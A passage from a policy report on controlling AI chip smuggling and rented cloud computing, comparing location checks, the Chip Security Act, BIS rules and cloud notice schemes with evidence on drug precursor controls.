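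The method should work well in Malaysia, which appears in many smuggling cases. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not respond to a landmark in Singapore over fibre in less than 20 milliseconds. A chip in Johor, just across the water, should respond in a small fraction of that time. Taiwan is more difficult because it is close to mainland China. A later design that is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends especially dense landmarks there.

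### What weakens the limit

Internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500. An honest owner's chip can therefore reply too slowly for officials to confirm its location. An owner can also delay the reply on purpose, but this only enlarges the area where the chip could be. Officials can treat any chip that takes longer than a set time to reply as unverified.

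Making a chip look closer than it is takes more effort, but radio and laser links can do it because light travels faster through air than through the glass in fibre. A regulator can allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. The check would then show only that the chip in Tokyo is within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, which no longer rules out Shanghai. Using a landmark in Tokyo itself solves this problem.

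Private fibre is a problem if the regulator assumes normal internet delays to get a tighter estimate of location. The later design makes this assumption, using a curve that covers about 95 per cent of past measurements. A smuggler with a direct private line could send signals faster than the design assumes without breaking any law of physics. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which someone with thousands of chips could afford.

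An attacker could also take over some of the landmarks, or copy the key from a chip and install it in a decoy, which would respond from Malaysia while the chip worked in China. A chip in a crate cannot respond, so the method does not cover shipping or storage. A correct response also does not show who is renting the chip.

### Tests on real chips

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the delay method on Nvidia's H100. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the idea on rented GPUs without special access. For an Nvidia B200, they used 169 internet measuring stations around the world and discarded one whose reading was physically impossible. Readings from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest station measured a round trip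 of 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometres.

The results were much less precise with fewer stations nearby. One test placed an older V100 GPU within 270 kilometres of its stated location, when the nearest reliable station was almost 300 kilometres away. In another test, with 30 distant servers, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, too large to rule out that a machine in Sofia was in Reykjavik. None of the hosts was trying to deceive the researchers, so the tests did not measure how well the method resists cheating.

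Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to solve the problem of stolen keys. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which competing parts of a GPU update a shared counter, and this order can serve as a fingerprint. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, they matched a single new fingerprint to the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. With two new fingerprints from the same GPU, they made no errors.

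Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious drawback for measuring distance. An attacker who sped up the calculation by 1 per cent would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to make a chip seem 2,900 kilometres closer than it is. Tee and Happel recognise this problem, and say they also need to test more GPUs and check that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature.

### Nvidia's software

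In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators monitor all their GPUs, and said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now free and generally available. An operator installs a small program that reports each machine's condition and groups machines by site. According to Nvidia, the software also checks every day that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. That check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

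Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing a location check based on the signal delay between a chip and Nvidia's own servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's description of the released product covers inventory, health monitoring and integrity checks, but not signal delay.

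The software is voluntary, so it can help an honest operator notice missing servers. A smuggler will simply not install it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some kind of check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, Senate leaders were expected to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. Lawmakers were still considering this in mid-November.

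The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require a security mechanism for advanced chips going abroad or changing hands there. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of a signal-delay check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. This is a sensible criticism, because an operator who knows the inspection date can borrow servers for the day. The bill also seems to leave out chips that are already abroad unless their owners move or sell them.

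The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. There is other evidence that tracking is feasible, since Alphabet reportedly uses similar technology to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

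Cost is not a strong objection either. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The higher figure would pay for 500 servers at $25,000 each, or about 30 eight-chip H100 servers.

### False alarms, privacy and trust

Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that location checks would produce many false alarms, and that better paperwork and end-use checks were more realistic. If a system checked a million chips a month and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a month, and a dozen officers could make only slightly more visits than that in a year. The later design in *Location Verification for AI Chips* would reduce false alarms by flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days. Chips in the same data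 centre also share a connection, so a thousand alarms might come from only a few sites.

Privacy is a smaller problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks based on signal delay protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A delay measurement shows roughly how far away a chip is, not what it is calculating, and a licensed buyer has already told BIS where its data centre is. The Commerce Department could choose inspections instead for operators who keep their chips offline for security reasons.

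The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that compulsory location features could create new vulnerabilities in the chips. Any new code that exchanges data with outside systems can contain mistakes, and a mistake in Nvidia's software could affect most of the world's AI data centres. Engineers can limit the danger by restricting the code to signing replies, but it would still need independent testing before every data centre had to run it.

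Customers may also stop trusting American chips. In mid-2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chip had location tracking and a remote shutdown function (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. It also gives the usual reply, that a delay check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

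The reply is correct, but buyers have reason to worry about what might follow. Before the bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting, and the proposals for both location-verification designs discuss slowing or disabling chips that fail a check. A promise to use the feature only for location would be more convincing if the law prohibited remote shutdown.

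Supporters argue that checks could increase sales, because BIS could approve exports that it would otherwise refuse. That may persuade a company in Malaysia that needs a licence, but a German company would gain nothing from this because it can already buy the chips without one.

None of these checks would stop a determined government from running smuggled chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that smugglers could fool a check that relies only on software, but argues that it would be hard to do so for thousands of chips. To keep the chips registered in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to keep up the deception for years. If he stopped responding to the checks, BIS would at least know which buyer to refuse in future.

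### Tracing seized drugs and chips

Chemists can sometimes identify the chemicals used to make a seized drug. The impurities in methamphetamine show whether the maker started from pseudoephedrine or P-2-P. In samples made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms can also indicate whether the precursor came from a plant, from fermentation or entirely from chemical synthesis. The DEA used such profiling to track producers' switch to P-2-P after Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine.

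Chemical profiling can link two drug seizures or show officials which chemical to watch, but it rarely identifies the distributor the chemical came from. For that, investigators still need invoices, labelled drums or a witness. Profiling has no real equivalent for AI models, because there is no established way to tell from a finished model which chips trained it.

A chip is much easier to trace than a chemical. A smuggler can replace the label, but the key inside the chip still identifies it, and a registry could link that key to the last lawful owner. Someone who bought a restricted server from a dealer in China could read its identifiers and learn which company in Malaysia or California had reported it as installed.

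## When computing is rented and nothing is shipped

A registry or a signal-delay check can establish that a chip is still in Johor, but not whether a company in Shanghai is using it over the internet. Cloud companies rent out their chips by the hour to customers, who run their own software on them, so a customer can get all the benefit of a chip without receiving one.

### No consignment and no importing authority

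Pre-export notification depends on a delay between order and delivery. While the goods sit in a warehouse or on a ship, the exporting and importing governments exchange messages, and either can hold the shipment. A customer who rents a chip uploads data and downloads a trained model, while the chip stays where it is and nothing passes through customs.

It is also unclear which government would receive the notification. Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. Malaysia hosts the machines, Singapore registered the customer, the United States regulates the provider, and the end user is in China.

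Small orders leave no time for checks, because anyone with a credit card can open an account and start a server within minutes. An Australian chemical exporter, by contrast, has to submit its details five working days ahead. Large orders take longer, because a customer who wants thousands of chips in one network usually has to negotiate a contract, and the provider may have to build the cluster first. A government could therefore require notice of large orders without delaying anybody.

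### What a cloud provider knows and can do

GMP could no longer track its permanganate once the customer left the shop. A cloud provider keeps the hardware and can close the customer's account at any time. To calculate the bill, it meters every chip for as long as the customer uses it.

The provider can also learn something about the work without reading the customer's data. Chips training one model exchange large amounts of data with each other for weeks. Chips serving a finished model to the public exchange more data with the outside world, and their workload rises and falls with the time of day. These signs are imperfect, and a customer could disguise them at some cost, but a chemical distributor has no comparable signs of how a customer uses a chemical.

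Closing an account does not undo the training a customer has already done. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a customer who has downloaded the latest copy can continue with another provider. If a provider discovers on day 80 of a 90-day run that its customer lied, it gets its chips back, but most of the training is finished.

### Does remote use count as an export?

For years, US export regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. BIS reached this conclusion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that needed a licence to ship a server to Beijing could therefore let a customer in Beijing use the same server in Malaysia without a licence.

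BIS narrowed this gap in May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned in guidance that a chip seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese customer, and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. But the guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training, which most Chinese AI companies would say they were doing.

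The November 2026 rule, which limits data centres that serve Chinese companies, goes much further, though it still does not treat renting as an export. It applies to the chips, so anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know the data centre will exceed the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, this includes a later change of use, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. An operator in Johor with 1,000 H200s (about 15.8 million TPP) could therefore need a licence to start renting all of them to a Chinese company.

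The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems. An operator that relies on the exception will need some idea of what its customer is running, because the same chips can train a recommender and a language model on the same day.

Existing data centres that miss the February deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy new chips every year, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to contest them.

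Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which BIS must now enforce. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, of acting too slowly against Megaspeed.

A chip that stays in the United States seems to be outside the new rule, because nobody exports it or transfers it abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending BIS's authority to remote use. It would also make the November rule easier for the bureau to defend in court. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill in 2025. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists it among four export-control bills with broad bipartisan support. The House had passed it by mid-November 2026, but the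 Senate had not.

### From proposed customer checks to the present rules

A know-your-customer check requires a seller to find out who the customer is and who is behind them. Egan and Heim proposed such checks for compute providers in 2023, arguing that controlling rented computing could be more precise than controlling chip sales. A government can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access later, neither of which is possible once a chip has been sold. They wanted providers to keep records and report high-risk customers above a threshold that officials would revise as technology changed, so that most developers would never notice the scheme.

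In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and seven colleagues, proposed that cloud providers secure customers' models against theft, keep records, verify what customers claim about their work, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators. A month earlier, Sastry and colleagues had suggested that both cloud providers and AI developers report large training runs. They recommended leaving small-scale computing out of any such scheme to protect privacy.

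BIS had already proposed something similar in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record their addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and stop working with those that refused. If a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had to report it within 15 days.

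The proposal rested on a January 2021 presidential order on identifying foreign customers and an October 2023 order that added the reports on AI training. Donald Trump revoked the second order when he returned to office in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of either part of the proposal. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such a bill would have little point if a compulsory reporting rule were in force.

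The customer checks that BIS did adopt are tied to chip exports. For example, since January 2026 it has required a list of remote customers for sales to China. Johnson reports that under the November rule, data centres must investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

These checks are narrower than the ones Egan and Heim wanted, which would identify who was developing the most powerful models, wherever the developer came from. The present rules mainly establish whether a customer is Chinese, Russian or from another embargoed country. A criminal group registered in Canada could pass them easily, as could an unknown start-up training a dangerous model in California.

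### Chinese companies that rented abroad

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to the Wall Street Journal. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the drives held the training data, which would have taken too long to send over the internet. The engineers planned to take the finished model home. Customs officers searching the suitcases would have found only data.

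The Journal later reported a larger arrangement, in which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 chips in all, from the server maker Aivres. Indosat placed them in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using most of a stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips run by Datasection, a Japanese company. BIS did not consider Japan a risky country, so a licence requirement based only on location would not have covered the arrangement.

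Megaspeed, which prosecutors are investigating over missing chips, also has an ordinary rental business, providing computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the New York Times found another company, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. In November 2026 Malaysia was preparing advice for data-centre operators, after the US government took action against companies there.

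These deals are good evidence that large Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad. They do not show how much computing Chinese companies rented in total, because journalists uncovered most of the deals, and a rental that nobody tried to hide is much easier to find than one made under a false name. They also do not show that the customers broke the law, since renting for ordinary commercial purposes was generally legal at the time.

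All the rentals with known numbers exceeded the limit that BIS has since set. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, they provided about 38 million TPP, or three times the limit. The chips in Jakarta provided roughly seven times the limit. Anyone planning a similar deal now has a reason to split it into smaller rentals that each stay under the limit.

### How far an order can be split

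The amount of computing a customer has to rent depends on the training run:

Chip-hours = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600)

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it sits idle much of the time waiting for data and for other chips, so a reasonable estimate is 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10^23 operations takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or 32 chips for 90 days.

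Both sizes come from the 2023 presidential order. It set 10^26 operations as the reporting threshold for most AI models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

The newer B200 can do about 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The costs below assume $4 per chip-hour. Actual prices vary with demand, and long contracts are usually cheaper.

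| Training run (operations) | H100s for 90 days | B200s for 90 days | B200 chip-hours | Cost with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 32 | 14 | 31,000 | $120,000 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 140 | 310,000 | $1.2 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 1,400 | 3.1 million | $12 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 14,300 | 31 million | $120 million |

The smallest run needs fewer than two eight-chip servers. Universities, hospitals and start-ups routinely rent that much, so a customer could place a single order without its size or the bill attracting attention.

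A customer could not hide the largest run from the company that owns the chips, but the government might not know about it unless the company had to report the order. The run would use almost as many B200s as Datasection reportedly ran in Japan in total. With H100s, it would need about 510 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota that most countries would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule as 790 million TPP, so this one customer would have used almost two-thirds of a country's three-year quota.

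BIS's limit of 12 million TPP lies between these extremes. That is about 330 B200s, which could do 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. A Chinese developer that stayed just below the limit at one data centre could match the training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months and reach 10^25 operations in about 13 months. The limit covers how many chips a customer uses at once, so a customer can make up for a smaller cluster by using it for longer. A run of 10^26 operations would be impractical because it would take more than ten years.

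Chemical thresholds have a similar weakness. A buyer could have accumulated a tonne of permanganate by making 218 purchases of 4.6 kilograms, like those in Medellín, and storing them. Computing time cannot be stored, but a partly trained model can be saved and moved, so a customer can train it in stages with several providers.

Splitting one large run among many accounts is much harder. If 300 accounts at one provider are working on the same model, their chips have to exchange data constantly over a network the provider runs. The provider can also add up the usage of accounts that share a payment card, an administrator or a login address.

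### Training spread over several sites

A customer could avoid a single provider's scrutiny by renting from many. A run of 10^26 operations would need 43 data centres for 90 days if each stayed just below the BIS limit. BIS counts linked data centres together, which should cover an operator that divides one customer's work among its own buildings. It is less clear whether the rule covers 43 unrelated operators that each rent out some chips, which the customer then connects with its own software. The operators may not know about one another.

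Splitting training across sites is technically difficult because the chips have to communicate. During normal training, they combine their results after every step, which may take only a few seconds. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and sending that over a 10-gigabit connection takes 160 seconds. If each step takes 10 seconds, exchanging results after every step makes training take 17 times as long, while exchanging them only every 500 steps adds about 3 per cent to the training time.

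Google DeepMind researchers tested this approach in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips each trained their own copy of a small language model and combined the copies about every 500 steps. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with constant communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 servers across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, close to the smallest run in the table, which a customer could have hidden at one site anyway.

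Large developers have trained models across sites at a much bigger scale, but openly and on their own networks. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres, and Microsoft has connected AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre. Distance alone is therefore not a barrier. But anyone doing this secretly with rented chips would have to cope with different equipment, slower connections and breakdowns at 43 companies, and invent a plausible customer for each.

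Some stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to split across separate sites. Many copies of a model attempt problems without needing to communicate with each other, and the developer uses the successful attempts to improve the model. As developers use more of their computing for this stage, they have less need to keep every chip in one building.

Definitions have to keep up with these changes. The 2023 order's interim test for cloud reports counted only models trained on machines in a single data centre, so a developer could have avoided it by using two. The November rule is better here, but BIS will still have to find out when supposedly independent customers are working together.

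### Using a finished model

Someone who wants to use a model rather than train one doesn't need a large order. One eight-chip server has enough memory to run DeepSeek's V3. At $4 an hour per B200 chip, that server costs $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month. A customer can rent it for an afternoon, download the published weights, do the work and delete everything.

A company that serves millions of people still needs thousands of chips near its users, so a limit on rented capacity can make it harder for a large Chinese company to sell its models abroad. A small group does not need that many chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small amounts of computing can support dangerous specialised systems, and that compute controls alone cannot deal with this.

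When a model is available only through its developer, the developer is in a similar position to a cloud provider. It keeps the weights on its own machines, knows which account sent each request and can refuse to answer. The temporary US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on this control. According to American Action Forum, officials were worried about the models' ability to help with cyberattacks and about a reported way of getting around their safeguards. For a model with published weights, the only control left at this stage is checking who rents the server, which is not very promising when a server rents for $32 an hour.

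### A notice system for cloud providers

A system modelled on the chemical one would have to concentrate on large customers. A workable threshold would be 300,000 B200-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, in any 12-month period. That is enough for a run of about 10^24 operations and would cost about $1.2 million. Counting hours over a year would catch a customer who rents a modest cluster for a long time, whom the BIS limit misses. Providers could calculate each customer's total from their invoices.

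Before such a customer started work, the provider would send a notice with:

- the customer's legal name and ultimate owner, and whoever is paying the bill
- the number and type of chips, and the dates
- the location of the data centre, and any other site connected to it for the same job
- the general purpose, such as training a model or serving one to the public
- whether the customer may rent the capacity to others.

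The notice would go to the government that hosts the data centre and the one that regulates the provider. The customer's government would receive the notice only if it was part of the system and not the target of the controls. Officials would have a fixed period to object to a customer's first order. Later orders could start at once, because the provider could still cut off the customer's access.

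Providers would also share incident reports, as drug investigators do through PICS. They might report a forged company document, a payment from an unrelated firm, or a customer who claimed to run a shopping website and then began a large training run. If one provider closed an account for such a reason, others would know to check the same people's next application carefully.

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering without being sued, as long as they follow certain rules. The Cloud Security Act would give cloud companies a similar assurance when they report to the government. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said companies needed "legal clarity". A provider that wrongly reports a customer may lose the customer and face a lawsuit.

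### Privacy, rivals and resellers

A notice based on invoices is much less intrusive than inspecting what customers run, but it still reveals who is doing research and roughly how much, which could matter to a newspaper, a law firm or a political group. Sastry and colleagues recommend research into ways to monitor workloads while revealing as little as possible. Without such methods, a government that starts by asking how many chip-hours customers use could easily go on to ask for their data.

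Catching split orders also conflicts directly with privacy. A customer who rents 100,000 chip-hours from each of five providers is above the threshold in total but below it with each provider. The central office can notice this only if it receives reports about customers who are below the threshold with every provider. Providers could submit coded identifiers and totals for customers above, say, a fifth of the threshold, and reveal a name only if the combined total exceeded the threshold. That would work if the customer used one identity, but catching a customer who used five front companies would require the kind of ownership investigation that BIS now expects from data centres.

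Records of chip-hours are commercially valuable too. A competitor that sees a sudden order for 10,000 chips can infer that a developer is about to train a new model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing and also build AI models or invest in companies that do, so a developer that rents from one may not want the others to see its orders. Chemical exporters have a similar worry about PEN Online, which only governments can use. A cloud system could also limit its notices to governments and let companies see only the incident warnings.

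Those warnings could also do harm. If several large providers refuse a customer because of one mistaken report, the customer may be unable to rent computing elsewhere. A business that is refused a chemical order loses one shipment, but a company whose products run in the cloud could have to close. The company would need a quick way to see and challenge the report, and someone other than the provider that made it would have to rule on the challenge.

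Providers outside the system are a bigger problem than outside countries were for Operation Purple. Permanganate from a country that did not take part still had to reach Colombia, whereas a customer can connect to a data centre anywhere. Chinese cloud companies have data centres abroad and little reason to tell the US government about their customers. The government can influence these companies through the hardware they use. American Action Forum attributes 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. BIS could make notices a condition of future licences, as it has with other customer checks. This would become less effective as Huawei's small share of computing capacity grows.

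Resellers can defeat even a system that every large provider has joined. A reseller rents capacity in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts, sometimes through a website where the chips' owner never learns who is using them. The owner then accurately reports one large customer but cannot identify the actual users. The Johor case appears to have had a similar structure, with YTL running the building, Speedmatrix running the chips and Alibaba using them. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer checks. A notice system would need to place the same duty on sellers at every level, and a provider could enforce it by cutting off any reseller that would not name its customers.

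## Whether the controls reduced supply: drug markets and chip exports

Stopped shipments and refused licences show that officials are enforcing a control, but the control works only if drug makers or chip buyers end up with less than they would have without it. Researchers have published tests of this for drug precursors since 2003, mostly using American data. Chip controls are newer and harder to test, and the evidence on them is much less direct.

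### Thirty-seven attempts to restrict precursors

Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effective ones were 5 of the 10 controls on wholesale trade, 7 of the 25 controls on retail sales, and both interventions in which the authorities shut down companies that were supplying traffickers.

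Most of the studies use an interrupted time series. The researchers follow a measure such as a drug's price, usually month by month, estimate from its past how it should have continued, and test whether its level shifted when the rule began:

Outcome = value expected from earlier months + *ω* × rule

"Rule" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so *ω* is the estimated size of the shift. Many researchers also check a drug that the rule should not affect, such as marijuana, which needs no precursors. If something else affected the targeted drug at the same time, *ω* includes that effect too. Giommoni and colleagues saw a high risk of this in seven studies.

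### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In 1995 the US government acted against companies that sold ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to methamphetamine makers. Between May and December, the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes of the two chemicals from three companies, according to the US Department of Justice. One manufacturer had bought about 191 tonnes of raw material, according to its records.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effect on the market:

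| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent | Same |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35 per cent | Same |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 per cent | Same |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. Measures from several independent sources changed together, and hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not fall. Dealers were selling methamphetamine that was only 20 per cent pure, which is hard to explain without a real shortage.

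*Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) had already examined a study in which James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu found large falls in hospital admissions after new federal rules in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Other data gave those findings only mixed support. The official national price series showed no rise in 1995. The four-month spike that Dobkin and Nicosia measured in California would be diluted in national figures, but a tripling of prices should have left some trace.

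Evidence from hospitals and police stations in 1995 is more consistent. National emergency department reports involving methamphetamine fell by 31 per cent, while those involving other drugs rose by 6 per cent. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996.

The 1989 result is less certain. Emergency reports for cocaine, heroin and marijuana fell in the same period, after the Colombian and American governments began a crackdown on cocaine. The 1989 law also covered chemicals used to make cocaine and heroin, so it may have contributed to those two declines, but it cannot explain the decline in marijuana reports.

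Reuter and Caulkins also objected that researchers were measuring the peak effect rather than the total effect. If admissions fall by half and then recover steadily over 18 months, the total reduction equals four and a half months of normal admissions. That is a worthwhile result from closing a few companies, but much less impressive than "halved" suggests.

The review's count of successes also calls for caution, because Giommoni and colleagues count a federal rule and the closure of suppliers as two effective interventions, although the studies are probably describing the same shortage. Cunningham's team attributed the 1995 fall in purity to the rule, which took effect that August, while Dobkin and Nicosia attributed it to action against suppliers. Their estimates of the fall are almost identical, at 68 and 70 percentage points.

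### Sodium permanganate and the price of cocaine

American production and exports of sodium permanganate had surged by December 2006, when the United States began regulating it. The chemical is a direct substitute for potassium permanganate, which is used to process cocaine. Cunningham, Callaghan and Liu reported that the purity-adjusted price of cocaine in the United States then rose by 100 per cent, purity fell by 35 per cent and the amount seized fell by 22 per cent. Essentially none of this had reversed by April 2011, when their data ended.

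*Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (2016) used survey answers from 723,283 people to estimate that the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 1.9 million, or 32 per cent, and had not recovered by the end of 2014. The numbers of heroin and marijuana users changed little when the rule began.

Caulkins wrote that Cunningham's work on cocaine was either the most significant drug policy paper of the century or wrong. Giommoni, who reviewed all twelve studies Cunningham led on precursor rules, gives two main reasons for doubt. One is that the effect appeared at once, even though cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street. Cunningham's team argued that the shortage began immediately because producers kept no stockpiles of the chemical. But cocaine already on its way north should still have delayed the effect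 on American dealers.

The other reason is that Colombia changed its strategy in the same year. Under a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, it put less effort into destroying coca plants and more into intercepting cocaine and closing laboratories. Cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent from 2006 to 2009. Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, also sent the army against traffickers in December 2006, the month the American rule took effect.

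The permanganate for a kilogram of cocaine cost about 25 cents, at the price GMP charged in Medellín and the ratio investigators used in Hong Kong. Even a hundredfold price increase would add only $25 to the cost of a product that sells for thousands of dollars, so a higher chemical price cannot have doubled the price of cocaine. For the controls to have done so, producers would have had to be unable to get enough permanganate for years, and unable or unwilling to sell less refined cocaine instead.

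Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking cocaine prices and purity outside the United States. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if a rule on sodium permanganate caused the American shortage, other countries should show the same disruption. Until someone finds that disruption, the data are good evidence that cocaine became scarce in the United States after 2006, but weak evidence that the rule was the reason.

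### One importer in Mexico

Unimed Pharm Chem, the Mexican company whose owner had $205 million in cash at home, provides a useful comparison. Mexico limited pseudoephedrine imports in November 2005, closed Unimed in March 2007 and banned almost all uses of the chemical in July 2008. Cunningham's team estimated the effect of each step:

| | Import limits, 2005 | Closure of Unimed, 2007 | National ban, 2008 |
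|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment admissions in Mexico | −12% | −56% | −15% |
| Voluntary treatment admissions in Texas | −11% | −48% | No clear change |
| Past-year methamphetamine users in the US | No clear change | −35% | Not tested |

Unimed was accused of illegally importing more than 60 tonnes of pseudoephedrine. Closing the company apparently did more to reduce supply than the nationwide ban on the chemical. Unlike the ban, the closure did not restrict people's access to cold medicine.

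This does not show that bans are generally weaker than prosecutions. The ban came 16 months after the closure, when methamphetamine makers had already lost a major source and begun to adapt. If Mexico had banned pseudoephedrine first, the ban might have appeared more effective.

The estimates for drug users are also less precise than they appear in the table. The number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by an estimated 277,000, or 45 per cent, but the 95 per cent range for that fall runs from 686 to 554,000. The range for the fall in past-year users, from 217,000 to 772,000, is well above zero, so a substantial fall is much more likely.

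Mexican rules also changed the drug itself. Methamphetamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and the "d" form is much more potent. Pseudoephedrine yields mostly the d form. The usual alternative, P-2-P, yields equal amounts of both unless the maker adds a purification step. After Mexico's 2005 import limits, the share of seized American samples that were mainly the d form fell by 40.5 per cent. Users may therefore have needed less treatment partly because each dose did less harm, even if the number of users did not change.

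### Odd dates and Canadian results

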